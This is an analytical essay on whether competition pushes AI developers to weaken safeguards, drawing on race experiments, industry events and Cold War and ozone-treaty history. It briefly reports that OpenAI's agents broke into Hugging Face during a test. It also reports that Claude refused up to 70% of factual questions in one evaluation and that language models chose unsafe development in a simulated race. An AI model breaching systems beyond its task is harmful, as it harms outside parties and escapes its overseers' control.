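Even a justified adjustment requires information that developers rarely have. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed one of the company's own thresholds. Judging a rival's model from outside would be harder still, especially if the rival kept some of its safeguards secret. A company that would save money by relaxing its rules also has a reason to underestimate its rival's precautions.

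Small increases in risk could also add up. If six developers in turn each make one change that raises the total risk by 5%, the total ends up 34% higher, although each developer could call its own change minor. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this process but not stop it, because OpenAI could keep weakening its safeguards as its rival did, as long as its own stayed slightly stronger.

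### Has any developer used its clause?

No frontier developer appears to have announced that it lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. OpenAI's rules require it to announce such a change, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it has not lowered its safeguards this way. The evidence is weaker for Meta and Microsoft, whose frameworks let them take competitors into account as part of an ordinary risk assessment.

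In the policy that replaced its promise to pause, Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". This means it gave up the promise because of what its rivals might do later, which fits the earlier models in which a firm races because it expects others to. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible commitment to safety makes rivals slow down too. If Anthropic had thought its promise was having this effect, it would have had a strong reason to keep it.

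Developers also have commercial reasons not to invoke such a clause. If a company announced that it was doing so, customers would learn that its product was about to become less safe. Williams and colleagues point out that if the product later harmed someone, the company could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because it had built a safeguard against that danger and then removed it. A company that wants weaker rules may prefer to rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did, or to leave the comparison with rivals vague.

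### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people match a careless rival. Participants competed online in pairs, each playing a company. Every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

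Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. For a player who had chosen unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for players who had chosen unsafe less often.

The incentives are easiest to see in a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with the 90% risk:

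- If both players are always safe, each earns 59 points.
- If one of them plays unsafe just once, that player expects 99 points and the other gets 8.6.
- If both are always unsafe, each expects 7.

So a single unsafe move against a safe rival pays very well, but both players lose heavily if they keep making such moves.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their preregistered predictions failed. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and how much risk they took in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices. Unsafe play differed by about a third of a standard deviation between these two groups and a 10% group that the researchers added later. The paper's regressions and discussion indicate more unsafe play in the 10%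 group, although one figure caption gives the opposite result.

The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this would raise the chance of an unsafe choice from 50% to about 70%.

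That estimate depends on the statistical method. The researchers had preregistered a type of model that allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that type of model, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for a player who had just been safe, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose unsafe again.

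The game also differs from the AI industry in important ways. A lead of half a step wins the whole prize, which exaggerates the reward for small advantages. Only the player who takes a risk is exposed to it, whereas a developer's mistakes can hurt outsiders. Participants could not talk to one another or to the press, as companies can. They were also online volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, with no customers or staff to answer to. The experiment supports the idea that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another, but it can't show how strongly frontier developers respond to a careless rival.

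### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study, and it uses their data on human players. For each of seven models, the researchers compared 60 players' records with those of 340 people:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
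| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 73% |
| **Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite** | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but different factors predicted its choices. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did, with 48% of the total predictive weight, but it had only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rival's last move had 51% of the weight, so this model reacted to a rival much as people did, though it took far fewer risks overall.

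Small changes to the instructions could outweigh these differences. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the researchers described the company's executive as most willing to take risks than when they described the executive as most cautious.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers questioned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table.

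These results describe how particular models respond to particular prompts. Google's models took the most risks, but that isn't evidence of how Google's managers would respond to a careless competitor.

### How rivals responded to Grok

Employees of two rival developers openly criticized xAI in July 2025, after it released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety tests. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He wrote on X that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI reckless in a post. He admitted that Anthropic and xAI's other rivals had faults too, but said they at least did some testing and published the results.

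xAI published a safety document for Grok 4 in August. The criticism may have helped, but xAI could have been planning to publish one anyway. Like Marks, Barak posted as an individual, so neither employer took a formal position or gave up any business. An employee can say such things more cheaply than a chief executive, who may need the rival as a supplier or a partner in lobbying.

Grok's failure a few months later was more serious. From late December 2025, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, often in public replies. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying users and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

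Most of the pressure on Grok came from governments. Google could also have applied some, because it competes with Grok and distributes it through its app store. Three US senators asked Google and Apple to remove the X and Grok apps, but both companies kept them available. Four months later, Anthropic became a major customer of Grok's owner, SpaceX, by leasing its computers. Continuing to distribute Grok and paying its owner are both forms of tolerance.

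Neither Google nor Anthropic is known to have loosened its image rules to match Grok's. They had little to gain, because sexualised images of real people are illegal in many places and would alarm the business customers who provide much of a developer's revenue. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what rivals would do if a competitor dropped a safeguard that customers found annoying.

### The joint safety tests of 2025

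OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in the summer of 2025 by each running its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

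Each company allowed a direct competitor to publish unflattering findings about its products, which suggests that rivals don't always ignore each other's faults. But the tests had little commercial cost. The models were already on sale, so neither company could delay the other's launch, and both had mixed results. Neither had promised to withdraw or change a model that did badly. Such tests can show a developer that a rival's safeguards are weak, which it would need to know before using a competitor clause.

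### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the company's work. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July, and there was early evidence that Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

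OpenAI did not make this pause depend on what its competitors did. The pause is evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which competition prevents any leading developer from stopping even briefly. However, it was short and followed an accident that OpenAI's own systems had caused. Another breach could have brought lawsuits and stricter regulation, so a company that cared only about profit might have paused too. A months-long pause over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone would be stronger evidence of restraint.

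The best-documented response to the breach from OpenAI's rivals was to call for common rules, though they could have used it to take OpenAI's customers. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September essay on slowing development, according to Business Today. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

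Factors other than the breach probably contributed. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a common standards body before the essay appeared. They also had a commercial interest in responding together, because an accident at one company can damage trust in all of them.

### Which promises depended on rivals

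In September, Anthropic promised unconditionally to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, so in this case a developer matched a rival's stricter safeguard instead of a weaker one. A company gives up some privacy by letting evaluators in, but it can keep training and selling models while they work.

A slowdown would require a developer to give up far more, and Amodei wanted rivals and governments to act together on it. Such a conditional offer is weak evidence of a developer's motives, because the developer gives up nothing until the others accept.

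The two promises differ in that developers have acted alone on measures that barely delay their products, but have asked others to join them on measures that would delay them more. This fits the idea that commercial pressure limits how much a developer will do for safety by itself, but it doesn't show that the pressure would make any developer drop the safeguards it already has.

### What the pledges had produced by December

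The evaluators arrived first. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic by October, and OpenAI signed an agreement with four outside firms. The measures that require several companies to act together were less advanced in early December:

| Joint measure | Progress |
|---|---|
| **Standards body** | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| **White House Accord: auditors and internal safety teams** | Due by 31 December 2026 |
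| **White House Accord: board committees and minimum internal standards** | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| **Paris call on AI security** | Announced on 9 November, without a timetable or sanctions |

The dates for the accord come from a 3 December meeting between its signatories and the Trump administration, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies said only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet on time. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris text, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). They agreed to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, and competition law would make it risky for the companies to agree on such a limit by themselves.

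The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could eventually do the most to stop a careless rival. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight before planning their own body, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its part in the plan in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Business Today reported that Altman had told staff the plan would have to go ahead without the US government in the lead.

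The AI companies are modelling their planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them, and an expelled firm loses most of its business because US law requires firms that deal with the public to belong. According to The Information, the AI companies plan to start without government oversight, so no law would require developers to join. A careless developer could refuse to join, or leave when a rule became expensive. The members would then have to decide whether to keep their own safeguards while it took their customers.

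## Export controls and nuclear sales: what governments did when security cost them trade

During the Cold War, a Western country that refused to sell the Soviet Union a useful machine lost the order, and a factory in another Western country might fill it. Members of an AI standards body would have much the same problem with a careless outsider.

Governments rarely chose to sell their most dangerous technology to a military enemy. But they often let commercial interests influence what counted as dangerous, and they sold much more freely to countries that threatened somebody else. This record is a demanding test of whether commercial ties lead to sharing with rivals, because a government has a duty to weigh an exporter's profit against the danger to its own citizens. If governments had armed their enemies for the sake of trade, companies would probably be no more careful.

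### Security externalities and relative gains

Trade makes both countries richer, and either can spend the extra wealth on weapons. Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, call this effect on military power a security externality, because trading firms do not count it in their profits. They predicted that countries would trade more freely with allies than with enemies, and that the difference would be larger when the world had two blocs than when it had several great powers. Their reasoning was that an ally is more likely to join an opponent when there are several powers, taking its gains from trade with it. Data covering 80 years from 1905 supported both predictions.

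Long (2003) notes in *Defense Pacts and International Trade* that other studies disagreed about whether alliances increase trade. Long found more trade between allies that had promised to defend each other, but not between allies with weaker commitments. OpenAI had a commercial version of the worry about trading with a rival when Cursor, an existing customer, became part of one.

Joseph Grieco (1988) argued that a government may refuse a profitable deal if its partner would gain more. In his formula, a deal that gives a country *V* and its partner *W* is worth

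*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

to the country, where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. If a sale gives the seller's country 3 and the buyer's country 5, it is worth 3 − 2*k* to the seller's country, which should refuse if *k* is above 1.5.

Duncan Snidal (1991) replied that this concern matters most when there are only two countries. When there are more, a country that turns down profitable deals falls behind those that accept them. An invented example shows how a second supplier changes the choice. Suppose *k* is 2, the seller's country fears only the buyer, and another supplier could fill the same order:

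| Who makes the sale | Value to the first supplier's country |
|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0 |
| **The first supplier** | −1 |
| **The second supplier** | −10 |

The first country would prefer a joint ban, but it would rather sell than let the second country make the sale. If the second country worries less about the buyer, with a *k* of 0.5, the sale is worth +2 to it, and it will sell unless somebody gives it a reason not to. A ban is therefore hardest to maintain when the suppliers disagree about how threatening the buyer is.

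Dale Copeland (1996) added that a country's behaviour depends more on the trade it expects in future than on its current trade. Suppose imports are worth 10 to a country, and losing them would cost it 20 because its factories depend on them. The expected value of trade is +7 if the country sees a 90% chance that trade will continue, but −2 if it sees a 60% chance, even though it imports the same amount in both cases. A dependent country that expects to lose its supplies may prefer to seize them or do without. Copeland's examples include Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 within months of losing American oil. The United States had cut off the oil in response to Japanese expansion, so the case is not a clean test of the theory.

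### CoCom and the limits of a joint ban

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. Its members, who eventually numbered 17, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and they had to agree unanimously on changes to the lists and on exceptions. CoCom had no founding treaty and no penalties, and each government enforced the rules on its own exporters.

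Western Europe traded more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, so it had more to lose from export controls. The members cut the export control lists heavily in 1954, largely because Britain wanted more trade. They had applied stricter rules to China since the Korean War, but Britain abandoned those rules in 1957 and most of the others followed. In the 1970s the United States itself often asked for more exceptions than any other member.

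In 1982, President Reagan tried to use sanctions to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, West German and Italian governments defended their companies' contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions before the end of the year.

#### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sales

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, shipped eight computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard between 1982 and 1984. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the control equipment. The machines could shape large propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a simpler model.

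An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The sales became public only in 1987.

Toshiba Machine charged the Soviet Union about $17 million for the machines. American estimates put the cost of tracking the quieter submarines in the billions. These estimates are uncertain, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. But even a $1 billion cost would have been almost 60 times the price of the machines, and Toshiba Machine did not have to pay any of it.

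Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan tightened its export laws. The US Congress considered harsh penalties against the whole Toshiba group, but American companies that bought its components lobbied against them. These customers had no part in the sale, but they had a commercial reason to want a mild response. Congress eventually banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and banned federal purchases from the parent company, Toshiba.

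#### When the controls held

Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) attributes CoCom's successes to the scope of its controls and the way the United States led. The allies mostly agreed to withhold goods with a direct military use. They resisted broader controls meant to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole, because these would have cost them ordinary trade. American leadership worked best when the United States accepted the same restrictions it asked of others and could explain why an item was dangerous. When it sought exceptions for its own exporters, the allies had less reason to restrain their own.

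If Mastanduno is right, AI developers would find it easier to maintain a joint limit on models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own than one on AI progress in general. The developer proposing the limit would also have to apply it to its own most profitable models.

### How competition weakened the rules on nuclear exports

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Reactor manufacturers were then competing hard for export orders, and some governments were helping them by offering more sensitive technology.

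Brazil had bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse, and it also wanted the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, either of which can produce bomb material. The United States would not let Westinghouse supply either technology. West Germany let its own manufacturer, Kraftwerk Union, offer both along with up to eight reactors, and in June 1975 West Germany signed an agreement with Brazil worth billions of dollars. France was meanwhile arranging to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

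Governments were in a race to the bottom. Offering the sensitive plants helped West Germany win the reactor orders, and a supplier that refused to include them was at a disadvantage, however good its reactors were.

Nuclear suppliers agreed to limit how they competed for sales. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany and other exporters began meeting in London in 1975, and what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines in 1978. Buyers had to accept inspections, and suppliers promised to "exercise restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Suppliers could still compete on price and quality. It helped that the two superpowers, although enemies, both stood to lose if more countries acquired the bomb.

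Under American pressure, France dropped its sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. West Germany promised in 1977 to license no more such exports, but it kept its contract with Brazil. Only one of the eight reactors planned under that contract has started operating, so the deal was much less profitable than its supporters had hoped.

Other interests have since influenced how the group applies its guidelines. In 2008 it exempted India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell reactors there, although the United States also wanted a closer relationship with India as a counterweight to China.

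### Did profit drive nuclear sales?

Matthew Kroenig and Matthew Fuhrmann both analyzed which countries received nuclear help in the second half of the twentieth century. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) covers only sensitive assistance, meaning help designing a bomb, large amounts of bomb-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) covers civilian cooperation agreements, which include everything from training to power reactors.

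| | Kroenig | Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | Fewer than 20 supplier–recipient pairs | More than 2,000 agreements |
| **Who tended to receive help** | Enemies of the supplier's enemies, and countries the supplier could not easily attack anyway | Allies, and enemies of the supplier's enemies |
| **Role of profit** | No support in the data | Secondary to strategic interests |

Kroenig reasons that nuclear weapons in another country mainly constrain states that could otherwise use force there. The United States can send forces almost anywhere, so it has the most to lose when nuclear weapons spread. West Germany had no prospect of fighting in South America, so it lost little military freedom by helping Brazil. France helped Israel, and the two shared an enemy in Egypt.

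Fuhrmann gives economic interests somewhat more weight. In his later book *Atomic Assistance* (2012), he finds that suppliers sometimes offered nuclear technology to oil producers to try to secure their oil. Still, both researchers conclude that governments mostly chose recipients for political and military reasons.

The evidence against a profit motive is weaker for the most dangerous sales, because there are fewer than 20 cases and a statistical test could easily miss a moderate effect. National measures such as total trade also poorly reflect the pressure on a government from one struggling manufacturer. In the Brazilian case, Kraftwerk Union's need for orders explains why West Germany wanted the deal, and West Germany's distance from any danger explains why it was willing to include the sensitive plants.

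Commercial interests therefore seem most likely to lead to sharing when someone else bears the risk. Outsiders would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, which is a reason not to rely on AI developers' self-restraint.

### When nuclear rivals shared safety technology

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) studies sharing that brought the supplier no sales. In one case, the Soviet Union received the basic design of a simple American lock against unauthorised nuclear detonation in the early 1960s. Ding argues that such sharing becomes harder as a safety technology becomes more complex, because the recipient then needs long conversations with the engineers who built it, and those engineers may reveal secrets by accident.

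The United States turned down a Chinese request in the 1990s for help with locks for nuclear weapons. By then, designers had built these locks much more deeply into the weapons than before. The United States did help Russia secure its nuclear material that decade, but only after scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had started visiting each other and building trust.

The danger of an accidental war gave the United States a strong reason to help in all of these cases, so that danger alone can't explain why its decisions differed. Danger alone probably won't explain what AI developers share, either. A developer can easily pass on a rule such as "do not let a model approve its own internet access", but it may be unable to explain a method for monitoring a particular model without describing how it built the model.

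### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use, and it has an interest in selling them to Chinese developers too. Sales to China made up $17.1 billion, or 13%, of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. The United States has restricted these sales since October 2022. Nvidia first responded by designing chips just below the permitted limit. When the government lowered the limit in 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20.

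US policy then changed direction several times:

| Date | US policy | Effect on sales |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | Required a licence for the H20 | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion |
| **July–August 2025** | Allowed the H20 again, with 15% of the revenue going to the government | About $50 million of sales in the quarter to October |
| **December 2025–January 2026** | Allowed the stronger H200 for approved buyers, with a 25% cut for the government | Few orders by November 2026 |
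| **November 2026** | Restricted shipments to data centres in other countries that Chinese companies could use | Too recent to judge |

The US government allowed H20 sales to China again after Nvidia lobbied for them, which suggests that Nvidia's commercial interest had some influence. But officials also argued that the sales would help security, because Chinese developers who relied on American chips would have less reason to buy from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. Nvidia would profit whatever the reason for allowing the sales, so we can't tell from the policy which argument persuaded the president.

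The government's share of the revenue does not correct the security externality, because it depends on the value of the sales and not on the harm they cause. On $10 billion of H200 sales, the government would collect $2.5 billion whether the buyers used the chips for shopping assistants or for planning cyberattacks. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

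#### How many chips reached China

China has bought far fewer chips than US policy allows. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that there had been a "paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. He was defending US policy and did not say how many chips China had ordered.

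Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

Copeland's argument helps explain why China might refuse chips it could use. China has seen the rules change so often that it can expect them to change again, so it has reason to accept weaker domestic chips now. Beijing had also told Chinese companies in 2025 to avoid some of Nvidia's products. If the aim of selling was to keep China dependent, the earlier bans may have undermined it. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. This offer gives China little reason to stop building its own chips.

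Licensed sales are only part of China's chip supply. The *Financial Times* found in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the April restriction. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. HeadTopics reports that the November 2026 rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The US government may find it easier to supervise American companies, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors. CoCom's history suggests that other countries will be less willing to enforce a rule that seems to protect American business.

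### Which safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues consider how rival states could work together on AI safety without strengthening each other. Besides the effect on capabilities, they ask whether joint work would expose other secrets and whether it would give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They judge two areas easier than the others:

- **Verification**, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system or its computers. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used would not make anyone's model more capable. But inspectors might learn how a data centre protects itself, and a partner might hide a flaw in the method that let it fake compliance. Publishing the method and paying people to find flaws would reduce that second risk.
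- **Protocols**, meaning written procedures and standards. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, for example, using only what both already know.

Joint evaluations are riskier. Testers try to get the best possible performance from a model, and their techniques can also improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues cite "think step by step", which began as a simple instruction to a model and is now part of how some developers set up their models. Tests of cyberattacks or weapons knowledge may also involve state secrets. Shared infrastructure is risky because a partner can use the computers to build something harmful.

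These are the researchers' judgements and do not come from a trial of joint projects. The researchers also did not compare the benefits, so the easiest areas for cooperation may not be the most useful.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The next round of talks was due in November, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. Bessent later said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing testing procedures would be fairly safe, but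 comparing ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities would be riskier.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be allowed to launch major military operations without human involvement. This goes further than the November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the Shenzhen talks included the new agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for human control of AI in general terms, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

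Two days before the summit, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was similar, although Hugging Face is not Chinese.

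The United States announced its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China objected and threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still discussed AI safety. Governments can evidently try to work with a rival on preventing accidents while denying it the means to build stronger models. Neither side loses sales or its lead by warning the other about an incident, which may be why such warnings were one of the first things they agreed on.

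### Where the comparison with companies fails

Companies should find it easier than hostile states to trade with their rivals. If a competitor gains more from a deal, a developer may lose customers or even go bankrupt, but the competitor can't invade it. Courts also enforce contracts between companies, whereas no court could have made the Soviet Union return a milling machine. Anthropic leases a whole data centre from SpaceX, and the Cold War superpowers made no closely similar deal with each other.

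Governments control exports partly to protect their citizens, however imperfectly. A developer's directors have no comparable duty to the public, so they usually need another reason to refuse a sale, such as fear of being copied. Anthropic had both motives, protecting the public and avoiding imitation, when it refused Chinese-controlled customers. The export record therefore probably gives too favourable a picture of what companies would do without regulation. Toshiba Machine, for example, knew what it was selling and lied to get its export licence.

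The technology also differs. A reprocessing plant takes years to build and is hard to hide, while a competitor can collect a model's answers through thousands of ordinary-looking accounts. Chips are much closer to the older cases because they are physical goods that only a few companies can make and that a government can stop at the border.

Companies also have to obey governments, which can help them cooperate or stop them. CoCom's member governments could agree to give up sales because they made the export laws themselves. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to withhold a product for security reasons, they would risk an antitrust suit unless the government had ordered or exempted the agreement.

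## Ozone, banking, nuclear power and chemicals: when companies accepted common rules

A government can order every competitor to give up the same product, so no company has to make a private deal with its rivals or fear losing customers to them. Governments began doing this in 1987 with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company Du Pont, the largest producer, opposed restrictions for over a decade and then supported a ban. Banks, nuclear operators and chemical companies have also accepted common safety rules, though these did not always improve safety.

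### Why Du Pont changed its position

Two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs could break down the ozone layer. Du Pont promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but lobbied against restrictions. American consumer companies began to abandon CFC sprays in 1975, and federal regulators then moved to ban most of them. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that US manufacturers lost 20% of the world market because of the American ban. When US regulators proposed further limits in 1980, Du Pont helped organise an industry group to resist them.

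Its scientists had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but these were all too toxic or too expensive, and the company later stopped funding the research. Then its position changed within three years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **Spring 1985** | British scientists discover a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| **September 1986** | Du Pont supports an international limit on CFC production |
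| **September 1987** | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires them to halve production by 2000 |
| **Late 1987** | Aircraft measurements link chlorine to the hole |
| **March 1988** | A scientific panel reports ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, and Du Pont announces that it will stop making CFCs |

Du Pont's position had evolved with the best available evidence, its executive Glas said in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*, points out that the company was still resisting effective controls in March 1988, the month of its announcement. In the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, a lawyer for an environmental group said that a "late conversion is better than no conversion at all".

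The timing suggests that science was not the only cause, since Du Pont supported a limit a year before the measurements that tied chlorine to the ozone hole. Evidence played a part, because Du Pont's own scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. But US officials were calling for an immediate 85% cut, and the head of the industry group expected strict American rules unless companies acted first. Rules in the United States alone could have sent more customers to European producers, as the spray ban had. A treaty would bind those producers too, and Du Pont's support depended on assurances that they would gain no advantage from it.

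Substitutes can't be the only cause either, because Du Pont had known about them for years. They would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless CFCs were banned. Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 5% as profit, which is $5,000. If a ban lets it sell 50 tonnes of a substitute at $5,000 a tonne and keep 15%, it earns $37,500. If it alone gives up CFCs, its customers go to a competitor and it may earn nothing. The prospect of profit therefore gave Du Pont a reason to support a common rule, but not to stop selling CFCs before its competitors did.

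Accounts differ on how hard Du Pont pushed for the treaty. Smith (1998) writes that between 1986 and 1988 Du Pont lobbied for a quick agreement and then for a stronger one. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a more reluctant company that publicly favoured a limit over an immediate cut and accepted the treaty because it was milder than the likely American rules.

After Du Pont had committed itself to the ban, the new market proved less profitable than it had hoped. Electronics companies, which had bought its most profitable CFC, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them altogether. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some substitutes that also damaged ozone.

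Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution that later changes improved. In 1990 governments agreed to end all CFC production by 2000. The treaty has since halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### How trade bans made it costly to stay out

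A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have kept making cheap CFCs while others protected the ozone layer. To prevent this, the treaty barred members from trading CFCs with non-members and from importing non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators. It exempted non-members that could show they met the same limits. CoCom, the Cold War export control committee, had no comparable penalty.

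The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade bans changed the choice each country faced. An invented example shows how. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country $100 million a year and brings it $20 million in benefits, with the rest of the benefit going to other countries. Without a penalty, it saves $80 million by staying out. Now suppose it would lose $200 million a year if every other country refused this trade, and proportionally less if only some did:

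| Share of its trade that is with members | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | $80 million | $40 million |
| **40%** | $80 million | $80 million |
| **80%** | $80 million | $160 million |

The country joins only above 40%. Each new member increases the pressure on the rest, so a treaty that gets past this point can attract nearly every country. The protocol took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which helped because no country had to bear the cost of joining a small group.

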